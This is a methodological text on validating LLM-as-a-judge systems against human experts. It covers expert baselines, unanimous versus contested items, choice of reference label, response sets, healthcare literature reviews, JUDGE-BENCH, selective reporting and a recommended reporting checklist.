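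Fan and colleagues checked for this problem by running the replacement test on imaginary judges that gave every answer the same score. Judges that always gave a 3 or always gave a 4 won about 51% of their comparisons with the experts. This is possible because the test counts how often a judge is closer, not how far off it is when it loses. A constant score of 3 is nearly right for many weak answers, and being six points too low on an excellent one counts as only one loss.

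None of these constant judges passed, partly because there were only 50 answers. With the margin of 0.2 that Calderon and colleagues recommend for experts, about 135 answers would give a judge that wins 51% of comparisons an 80% chance of beating a typical expert, before any correction for multiple tests. With a margin of zero, the same judge would need tens of thousands of answers. This is another reason to use a small margin when experts disagree. Researchers should also report how a constant judge performs on the same answers.

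## What averages hide about clear and contested items

Suppose a test set contains 100 answers. Experts would all give the same verdict on 50 of them and are evenly split on the other 50. Two experts agree on all 50 clear answers and on about 25 of the contested ones, so the expert baseline is 75%. A judge that gets five of the clear answers wrong agrees with an expert on 45 clear answers and about 25 contested ones, or 70%. The five-point gap comes entirely from five verdicts that no expert would have given, but a reader who sees only the averages could mistake it for ordinary differences of opinion.

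The gap between the judge's score and the baseline equals the share of clear answers multiplied by the judge's error rate on them, so it shrinks as the share of contested answers grows. With 90 clear answers, the same judge would score 86% against a baseline of 95%. With only 20, it would score 58% against 60%.

The judge can even score above the expert baseline. If experts split 80 to 20 on the contested answers and the judge always gives the more common verdict, the judge agrees with experts 85% of the time, while experts agree with each other 84% of the time. The judge still makes five mistakes that no expert would make.

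### Results on unanimous and divided items

To look for this pattern in existing datasets, Elangovan and colleagues sorted the items by how much the human raters agreed. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, five annotators had decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled each item 20 times, and the researchers compared its most common label with the annotators' majority label.

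| Dataset and items | Share of items | Alpha, annotators with each other | Alpha, judge and majority | Match rate, judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (matched set), all | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five annotators agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |
| SNLI, all | 100% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 76% |
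| All five annotators agree | 55% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 80% |
| Four agree | 28% | 0.39 | 0.62 | 76% |
| Three or fewer agree | 15% | 0.03 | 0.37 | 61% |

On MNLI as a whole, the judge seems slightly better than the annotators (0.72 against 0.70). But it contradicted all five annotators on 11% of the items where they were unanimous, and on 20% of such items in SNLI. In one SNLI item, three women in dress suits walk by a building, and all five annotators said it follows that three women are travelling on foot. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, repeatedly answered that it does not follow. A second run would not fix such errors, since Claude's 20 answers on the unanimous MNLI items agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.97.

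SummEval has three expert ratings for each news summary. For coherence, the experts' alpha with each other was 0.55, and the judge, Mistral Large 2, had an alpha of 0.49 with their median score. On the 12% of summaries that all three experts scored identically, the judge's alpha fell to 0.35. For relevance, the experts' alpha was 0.40 and the judge's was 0.38, but the judge's rose to 0.43 on the summaries the experts scored identically.

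The coherence figure is low because Mistral rarely used the ends of the scale. It gave no summary a 1 and almost none a 5, whereas the experts' median score was 5 for over 24% of them. Experts also agreed most at the two ends, so the judge's narrow range lowered its agreement with them most on the clear summaries. It still put those summaries in roughly the right order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.56 on the full set. A developer could probably correct much of this error by changing the prompt or rescaling the scores.

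The MT-Bench results are much less certain. Elangovan and colleagues used only comparisons with at least three human votes, for three pairs of chatbots. The raters were unanimous on 51 of these comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 40 (78%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 88%). Alpha can be misleading in such small groups. For one pair of chatbots, GPT-4 matched 22 of 26 unanimous verdicts, but its alpha was −0.05 because the raters nearly always preferred the same chatbot.

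These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the raters were not domain experts, so the size of the gaps may be quite different for current judges and professional panels. The reason for splitting the results still applies, because it follows from the arithmetic of averages.

### Why unanimous items exaggerate the gap

One objection is that the annotators' alpha of 1.00 on the unanimous items is guaranteed, because the researchers chose those items for the annotators' agreement. Nobody else, including another annotator, could be expected to match it. Likewise, the annotators' agreement on the divided items has to be low, because those items were chosen for their disagreement.

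Elangovan and colleagues simulated this effect with two annotators who give yes-or-no labels and a judge that labels at random. When the annotators agree with each other on only 30% of the items, the random judge still agrees with each of them on about half. The judge will look better than the annotators whenever they disagree on more than half of the items, so a judge's lead on divided items is not evidence of skill.

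Researchers can make the comparison fair by setting one expert aside before choosing the items. They then choose items on which all the other experts agree, and score both the judge and the held-out expert on those. The published figures for MNLI are enough to estimate how the held-out annotator would score. The 58% of items with five matching labels always qualify. The 25% with a single dissenter qualify only if the dissenter is the person set aside, which happens one time in five and adds 5% of items. The held-out annotator therefore agrees with the other four on 58 of every 63 qualifying items, or 92%.

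The table shows the same calculation for SNLI and for QAGS, a set of 953 items in which three annotators checked whether a text was factually consistent with its source.

| | MNLI | SNLI | QAGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B |
| Judge's match rate when the whole panel agrees | 89% | 80% | 94% |
| Held-out annotator's match rate when the others agree | 92% | 91% | 85% |
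| Judge's match rate on the same items | 88% | 80% | 91% |

The judge's shortfall drops from 11 points to 4 on MNLI, and from 20 to a still large 11 on SNLI. On QAGS, the judge is six points ahead of a held-out annotator, although it contradicted a unanimous panel on 6% of the items. Splitting the results can therefore make a judge look better as well as worse, as long as a person is tested the same way.

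### Lucky agreement among the agreed labels

Held-out annotators fall short of 100% partly because some items only look clear. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, estimate how many. In their model, annotators always agree on easy items and label hard ones by coin toss. Some of those labels match by chance, so some hard items are counted as clear.

In the example with 50 clear and 50 contested answers, two experts would agree by chance on about 25 of the contested ones. A researcher who kept only the answers on which both experts agreed would have about 75, a third of them contested. If three experts all had to agree, the contested share would fall to 20%, and with five it would fall to 6%.

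Beigman Klebanov and Beigman also calculate a cautious upper limit on the share of hard items among those the annotators agree on. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items, use both labels equally often and agree on 900, for a kappa of 0.80. The 100 disagreements suggest that the 900 include about 100 more hard items. The upper limit, at 95% confidence, is about 125, or 13.8% of the 900. A third annotator would lower this limit to 7.7%. With only two annotators, keeping it at 5% would require them to disagree on no more than 33 of the 1,000 items, for a kappa of 0.93.

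Conversely, a dataset with a low kappa can still contain a reliable set of clear items. If five annotators all agree on 660 of 1,000 items, their kappa is most likely about 0.64, which many researchers would reject as too low. But if annotators answer hard items by coin toss, all five rarely match, so at most 5% of the 660 are hard items. Under this model, kappa is approximately the share of easy items, so in the 50/50 example the experts' kappa is 0.50 and half of the answers are clear.

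The hidden items also make judges harder to compare. If 125 of 900 reference labels are coin tosses, two equally good judges could differ by up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9 percentage points, through luck on those items alone. That limit comes from a very cautious inequality. The usual normal approximation gives about 16 answers, which is still enough to reverse a close ranking.

The coin-toss model is too simple for some data. Coin tosses between two labels would produce twice as many 3–2 splits as 4–1 splits, but on MNLI 4–1 splits are more common than all closer splits combined. Many contested items therefore lean towards one label. If 80% of annotators favour a label, five of them will all agree by chance 33% of the time, compared with 6% for an evenly split item. The model would then underestimate how many unanimous items are contested, but a held-out annotator would still sometimes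 disagree on those items.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recommend testing only on items experts agree on, because nobody can yet say how a hard item should be labeled. This is a good way to find errors no expert would make. But a judge in use also has to grade contested answers, and its score on clear ones doesn't predict how it will grade those.

### How the reference label changes the score

Researchers can also combine the same expert labels into very different references. The table uses the 50/50 example again, with a panel of three experts. The judge gets a tenth of the clear answers wrong, and a fourth expert gets none wrong.

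| Reference | Answers scored | Judge | Fourth expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert's label | 100 | 70% | 75% |
| Majority of three | 100 | 70% | 75% |
| Any label that at least one of the three gave | 100 | 89% | 94% |
| Strict consensus (only answers on which all three agree) | About 63 | 82% | 90% |

The judge's score ranges from 70% to 89% even though its verdicts never change. The majority is no easier to match than a single expert here, because chance decides the majority when experts are evenly split on an answer. The majority is easier to match when experts lean towards one verdict, as in the earlier calculation of the best possible judge.

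The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* gives a real example, the judge whose agreement score was 0.83 with at least one expert and 0.51 with the majority. The figures come from *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), in which four medical experts and GPT-4 compared 246 pairs of summaries of patients' questions, medical answers and consultations. For each pair, they chose the better summary or declared a tie.

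| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and at least one of the four experts | 83.1% |
| GPT-4 and the majority of the four | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 and an individual expert | 36.7% to 50.5% |
| GPT-4 and the majority of three experts | 47.0% |
| Held-out expert and the majority of the other three | 45.1% |
| All four experts with each other | 19.2% |

The 83% is much less impressive than it looks, because the experts disagree so often that at least two of the three possible verdicts count as correct on most pairs. Based on the reported splits, a judge that chose at random would match at least one expert on roughly 60% to 76% of the pairs.

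The comparison with a held-out expert is the fairest in the table, and in it GPT-4 was about level with the experts. The paper also gives 47.4% for the held-out experts, which would put them slightly ahead, but its four group results average 45.1%. With either figure, matching the experts is weak evidence that GPT-4 can recognise a good summary, because the experts agreed so little with each other, with average kappas of only 0.04 to 0.24 across the five sets of summaries.

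GPT-4 matched no expert on 42 pairs. On 7 of them, it chose a summary that none of the four experts had chosen, often because it missed a clinical detail. On 23, it called a tie, often between very similar summaries, where the experts had picked a winner. On the remaining 12, it called a tie where two experts preferred one summary and two preferred the other. A majority vote counts such a split as a tie, so these 12 verdicts are correct when compared with the majority vote but wrong when compared with each expert.

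Ties also affected the results because, as on MT-Bench, a GPT-4 choice that changed with the order of the pair counted as a tie. On the summaries of consultations, GPT-4 matched the majority on 71% of the 17 pairs where its choice had changed, but on only 45% of the other 33. Chen and colleagues explain that the experts were often divided on the pairs where GPT-4's choice changed, which also produced ties. So some of GPT-4's agreement on contested pairs came from its own inconsistency.

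The choice of reference can also change which judge comes first. When the three SummEval experts all gave different scores for relevance, Mistral had the highest Spearman correlation with their median (0.42, compared with 0.36 for Claude 3 Sonnet). With a single expert's scores as the reference, Claude was ahead, 0.22 to 0.19.

Each type of reference suits a different purpose:

- A single expert's label allows a direct comparison with the expert baseline, provided that researchers use each expert in turn and average the results.
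- A majority label reduces individual errors, but a 3–2 vote then counts as much as a 5–0 vote. Publishing the votes lets readers separate the two.
- Strict consensus is best for finding errors that no expert would make. It can discard most of the data, however, and would have left only about 47 of the 246 pairs of medical summaries.
- An adjudicated label, which experts settle by discussion or by asking a senior colleague, can correct a mistake that most of the panel made. On a truly contested item, though, it may only record the adjudicator's preference, and another adjudicator might decide differently.

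Agreement with at least one expert is too lenient to be the headline figure. It is more useful for finding the items on which the judge agreed with none of the experts, so that an expert can read them.

### When more than one answer is defensible

All of these references assume that each expert has one verdict in mind. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine *rating indeterminacy*, in which a single rater considers several labels reasonable. It can arise when the item lacks context or when the instructions don't fully define the quality being rated, such as toxicity.

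Most studies use *forced choice*, in which raters must pick one label even if two seem right. This loses information. Suppose half of the raters call a comment toxic and half do not. They may all be sure of their answers, in which case any verdict contradicts half of the panel. Or they may all think both labels are reasonable and pick one at random, in which case neither verdict is an error. The forced choices look the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover the raters' full views from forced choices only if the instructions specify what to choose whenever several labels seem right.

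Forced choice can also make a judge and the raters seem to disagree when they see every item the same way. Suppose they agree on 60 of 100 comments and both consider the other 40 arguable. If the raters call 90% of the arguable comments harmless and the judge calls 90% of them toxic, their labels will match on only about 7 of the 40. The overall match rate will be 67%, although their views are identical. A moderator who wants to remove every arguably toxic comment could use the judge without any loss.

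Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters and judges for a *response set*, meaning every label they consider reasonable. Researchers then compare how often each label appears in the raters' sets and in the judge's. The measure must also penalise unnecessary labels, since otherwise a judge that called every label reasonable would never be wrong. With yes-or-no labels, it is simpler to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

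Using response sets instead of forced choice can change which judge ranks first. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. Toxicity is especially vague, so the effect may be smaller for a question such as whether an answer mentions a drug's maximum dose.

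Elangovan and colleagues propose another way to avoid a single correct label, which is to compare the whole distribution of ratings. They group items by the experts' median score, then pool all the experts' ratings in each group and all the judge's. For each group, they calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P / A) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / A)

where P and Q are the shares of the experts' and the judge's ratings that fall on each score, and A is the average of P and Q. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The final figure is the average over the groups, weighted by their size. The published code uses natural logarithms and takes a square root, so the reported values have a maximum of 0.83 instead of 1.

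An invented example from the paper shows the advantage:

| | Experts' scores | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2, 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Item 3 | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Alpha with the experts' median | | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Spearman correlation with the median | | 0 | 0.87 |
| Distance between distributions (lower is better) | | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Every score Judge A gives matches at least one expert's score, while none of Judge B's do. Alpha is the same for both judges, but the correlation is higher for Judge B and the distance between distributions is smaller for Judge A.

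The method also detects Mistral's narrow range on SummEval. For coherence, the distance was 0.36 on all the summaries but 0.69 on the unanimous ones, close to the maximum. But because the method pools ratings within each group, a few serious errors can go unnoticed, such as a 4 for a summary that every expert scored 1. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for the unanimous items as well.

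Matching the distribution of expert labels is also a different goal from giving the best single verdict. A judge that always gives the more common label agrees with individual experts more often than one that matches the distribution, but its verdicts don't show the minority view.

Comparing distributions doesn't solve the problem of forced choice, because the ratings still contain only one label per person. Guerdan and colleagues found that the Jensen–Shannon measure was also unreliable when raters considered several labels reasonable. A new study can avoid this problem by asking raters for response sets, but for most existing datasets researchers would have to go back to the raters.

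## What reviews show about how agreement is reported

Most of the studies described so far measured how often experts agree with each other, but many researchers who validate a judge either don't measure this or don't report it. The best evidence of this comes from healthcare, where two teams reviewed the published studies in 2026.

The larger review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, covers 134 studies. The reviewers searched five databases for papers from January 2023 to February 2026 whose title or abstract included a phrase such as "LLM as a judge". They found 541 records. Removing duplicates and papers from other years left 273. They read 157 papers in full and kept 134.

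The reviewers coded 18 fields for each study, including the task, the judge model, the agreement statistics and the number of items. One yes-or-no field records whether the study compared its judge with human experts, but the review doesn't report how many studies did. Its pooled results cover at most 35 of the 134 studies.

| Statistic | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
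| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

None of these figures comes with an expert baseline. The codebook has no field for a baseline, nor for the number of experts, their training or the reference label. The reviewers conclude that judges often show moderate to strong alignment with experts, but this describes only the size of the figures and doesn't mean that judges agree with experts as well as another expert would.

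### What a median can't show

The pooled match rates come from different tasks. The lowest, 0.66, is for choosing among four possible relations between biomedical terms, and the highest, 0.96, is for scoring multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. A match rate of 0.83, the median, could be far below the experts' agreement with each other on one of these tasks and above it on the other.

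The three medians come from different sets of studies. If there are two labels and the judge uses each as often as the expert does, a kappa of 0.78 requires a match rate of at least 0.89, and a match rate of 0.83 allows a kappa of at most 0.66. So the studies that reported kappa either used more labels or had better agreement than those that reported match rates.

Each judge has to be compared with the experts in its own study, so a median baseline would not solve the problem. Suppose that in three studies the judges' agreement with experts is 0.70, 0.83 and 0.95, and the experts' agreement with each other is 0.75, 0.82 and 0.97. The judges have the higher median (0.83 against 0.82) but the lower agreement in two of the three studies.

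One pooled study, on how language models communicate with patients leaving hospital, reported both a match rate and a kappa. Its judge, DeepSeek-V3, had a match rate of 0.80 but a kappa of only 0.59. The reviewers use it to show that kappa can be much lower when one label dominates. The two figures imply a chance agreement of

E = (0.80 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.51

If there were only two labels, chance agreement of 0.51 would mean a split of roughly 58 to 42, so neither label dominated. Even with an equal split, a match rate of 0.80 would give a kappa of 0.60. If there were five labels, equal use would give chance agreement of only 0.20, so 0.51 would point to a dominant label. A reader needs the label frequencies to know which explanation is right.

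When a study reported several results, the pooled figures also seem to favour the better one. If the review pooled the medical summaries study by Chen and colleagues, it must have used the 0.83 agreement with at least one expert, not the 0.51 with the majority, because no pooled match rate is below 0.66. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 when the concepts had been altered. The review can't have pooled the 0.24, because no pooled kappa is below 0.59. The highest correlation, 0.94, is for one of five qualities in a study of psychosocial safety.

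### Putting the baselines back

Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, paid more attention to the experts. They screened 11,727 records from six databases and included 49 studies, 16 of which they found through citations, preprints and proceedings. Thirteen of the 49 used no human experts. The other 36 used a median of three, and six studies didn't give the experts' credentials. Three more studies had only one expert, according to the review's tables, so at least 16 of the 49 could not have measured agreement between experts.

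Even when a study measures agreement between experts, a review may omit the figure. Only two entries in the review's main table of studies list human agreement alongside the judge's. The entry for Szymanski and colleagues, for example, omits the agreement between experts. The table below supplies the baselines for four studies from the two reviews.

| Study | Judge's figure in the review | Expert baseline | What the comparison suggests |
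|---|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues | 64% to 68% | 72% to 75% | The judge is worse than an expert |
| Chen and colleagues | 83% with at least one expert, 51% with the majority | 45% for a held-out expert against the other three, where the judge scores 47% | The judge is about level, but agreement is low |
| HealthBench | Macro F1 of 0.57 to 0.71 | 0.57 to 0.73 | The judge is about level |
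| Bedi and colleagues | ICC of 0.47 | 0.43 | No clear difference, given the small sample and unequal references |

A judge with a match rate of 68% falls short of its experts' agreement with each other, while one with 47% is level with its experts' agreement. Without these baselines, the first judge would look much better. None of the four judges appears to be at expert level because of a high match rate, and the two that are most clearly level with their experts have modest rates.

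Li and colleagues discuss the HealthBench and Bedi baselines in their text but mistake them for "fundamental performance ceilings", although Bedi and colleagues' jury scored above its own baseline. This mistake also affects the review's safety advice, which allows an error rate of up to 0.30 for a chain of judges used only for research. Li and colleagues chose that limit because they take a macro F1 of 0.73 between physicians to mean that physicians unavoidably disagree on about 27% of cases. But macro F1 does not measure how often physicians agree, and the HealthBench physicians disagreed on about 22% of items. The best possible judge would disagree with a physician on only 13% to 22% of items, so the limit is too high.

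The review's ranges by type of task also need careful reading. Li and colleagues report agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 on summaries and reports, and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. The health studies described earlier show a similar pattern, but these ranges are weak evidence for it because they mix match rates, ICCs and F1 scores. The 0.93 seems to be the share of AI-written clinical documents that raters found usable, which is not a measure of agreement. Both ends of a related range for diagnosis and medical knowledge (0.53 and 0.90) match figures in a study that compared AI models only with each other.

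### JUDGE-BENCH

A review reflects the choices of every team it covers. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* by running the AI judges themselves. Their benchmark, JUDGE-BENCH, combines 20 existing datasets with human ratings of more than 70,000 items, including translations, summaries, conversations and chains of reasoning. They tested 11 models, using the human raters' original instructions where available.

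GPT-4o had the highest average correlation on graded ratings, 0.50, and tied for the highest average kappa on categories, 0.28. Its kappa ranged from −0.24 on a set of chatbot safety ratings to 0.84 on a test of whether answers follow instructions. These models are now old, so the scores are out of date, but the wide range shows that an average is a poor guide to agreement on any one task. All the models also agreed with people better on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is what most AI judges grade.

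Some of the low scores reflect unusable replies rather than poor judgment. On 3,701 pairs of medical questions and answers, models often gave advice or explanations instead of a label. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each unusable reply with a randomly drawn label, which helped lower GPT-4o's average kappa to 0.01. A study that dropped those replies instead would probably report a higher kappa for the same model.

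On graded ratings, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria, but they call this speculative. The gap could also come from the tasks, because the two groups mostly rated different datasets. For example, professional translators scored translations, while non-experts judged whether a reply fitted a conversation.

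The difference disappears in one dataset that has expert and crowd labels for the same 350 chatbot conversations. Averaged over the six models with the most usable replies, kappa was about −0.10 with the experts and −0.12 with the crowd. But the models avoided calling anything safe and agreed with neither group beyond chance, so this is weak evidence that expertise makes no difference.

### An upper bound that includes the rater's own score

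JUDGE-BENCH reports human agreement beside the judges' scores for only 14 of the 32 rows in its main results, those where several individual ratings are public. For each of these rows, Bavaresco and colleagues repeatedly drew one rater's score per item, compared the drawn scores with the combined scores of all the raters, and averaged the results over 1,000 draws. They call this average an upper bound on what a model can achieve.

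The combined score apparently includes the rater being tested, which raises the result. If k raters correlate with each other at R, one of them correlates with the average of all k at

√((1 + (k − 1)R) / k)

When three raters score at random, R is 0 but this figure is still 0.58, because each rater's own scores make up a third of the average. The table uses the earlier formulas for scores to compare this figure with the two reference points that matter for a judge.

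| Correlation between two raters | One of three raters and the average of all three | A fourth rater and that average | Perfect judge and that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

The JUDGE-BENCH figure is therefore always too high as a baseline. As a ceiling for a panel of three, it is too high if the correlation between any two raters is below 0.25 and too low if it is above that.

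On DailyDialog, where people rated how plausible a reply was, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.69 and the upper bound was 0.79. The raters' alpha was 0.59. If we treat that as the correlation between two raters, another rater's correlation would be about 0.7. On that assumption, GPT-4o was about as good as one more rater, although comparing it with the upper bound makes it seem well short of human agreement.

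Three other datasets have upper bounds of 0.56 to 0.62 on graded ratings and alphas of about 0.1. These bounds are close to the 0.58 that random raters would produce, so they are of almost no use for estimating how well a judge could do. GPT-4o reached 0.54 and 0.59 on two of the three, slightly more than a perfect judge should manage if raters correlate at 0.1. The raters probably ranked the items more similarly than alpha suggests, since alpha also falls when some raters are harsher than others.

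### Which results get published

Many researchers validate a judge only because they need it to score a benchmark or a new system. If the judge fails, they have good reason to replace it and report only the one that passed. Neither healthcare review measured the effect of this selection, so its size is unknown, but a simple calculation shows how it could work.

Suppose many teams test judges that all have a true match rate of 75%, each on 50 items, and publish only if the observed rate is at least 80%. About a quarter of the teams would reach 80% by luck, and their published rates would average 82.5%. With 500 items each, fewer than one team in 100 would reach 80%. Selective publication therefore biases results most when studies are small. A confidence interval helps in interpreting an individual result, but pooling the published results would not remove the bias.

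A team can also select within a single study. It can try several judges or prompts on the same items and report the best, as with the 12 judges and combinations of judges in the Swiss law study. It can rewrite the rubric until agreement on a set of items improves, then report agreement on those same items. It can also choose the items, or use coauthors as experts. None of this is necessarily dishonest, and it is sensible to improve a judge before using it. But the final figure should then come from items and, ideally, experts that were not used to improve the judge.

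Teams can also report the expert baseline selectively. If a judge agrees with the experts less often than they agree with each other, the team can report the judge's match rate, say 83%, and leave out the baseline. Readers will assume that nobody measured it. Posting preprints doesn't prevent this, because authors choose what to include in those too.

JUDGE-BENCH is less exposed to selection because Bavaresco and colleagues had no judge of their own to defend. GPT-4o's average kappa there was 0.28, far below the median of 0.78 in the healthcare review. Selection may explain part of the gap, but the comparison can't show how much because JUDGE-BENCH also used different tasks, models that were older on average, and prompts that were not tuned to each dataset.

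### What a study should report

Li and colleagues ask every healthcare study to report agreement between experts, and to do so before evaluating the judge. For judges whose verdicts could affect patients, even indirectly, they also require the judge's agreement with experts and details of the experts' credentials. For the riskiest uses, the experts who help develop the judge must be different from those who validate it. These are sound rules, but a study could follow them and still compare an average with an individual, or a kappa with an ICC. The problems described in this section and earlier ones suggest a fuller minimum:

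| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Judge–expert agreement and the expert baseline | A match rate of 68% can be better or worse than an expert's |
| Confirmation that both figures use the same items, instructions and statistic | Otherwise the gap may come from easier items or a more lenient measure |
| The reference label, and how the study treats ties and disagreements | The same judge can score 0.83 or 0.51 |
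| The number of items, with 95% intervals for both figures and for the difference between them | A lead of ten points on 50 items may be luck |
| How often the judge and the experts used each label, preferably as a full table of counts | Chance agreement and missed rare errors depend on it |
| The number of experts, their training, how many rated each item and whether they helped build the system | Three coauthors are weaker evidence than three independent specialists |
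| Every judge and prompt tested on these items, and what happened to unusable replies | The best of 12 results is probably too high |

Confidence intervals should reflect how researchers collected the items. One study reviewed in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reached 0.89 agreement on 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays. Statements from the same summary are likely to be easy or hard together, so researchers should resample whole summaries. Treating the statements as independent would make the result look more precise than it is.

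Most of this fits in a few sentences. An invented study of dietary advice could report it as follows:

*Three registered dietitians who had no part in building the system independently marked the same 200 answers as pass or fail, using the judge's instructions. Both the dietitians and the judge passed 71% of answers. Two dietitians gave the same label on 81% of answers (kappa 0.54), and the judge matched an individual dietitian on 77% (kappa 0.44). The difference was −4 points (95% interval −9 to 1). We chose the judge and its prompt on a separate set of answers, and every reply was usable.*

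This paragraph shows that the judge is probably a little worse than a dietitian and that the data don't rule out a gap of nine points. A reader couldn't learn either of these things from the sentence "The judge agreed with experts 77% of the time" alone.
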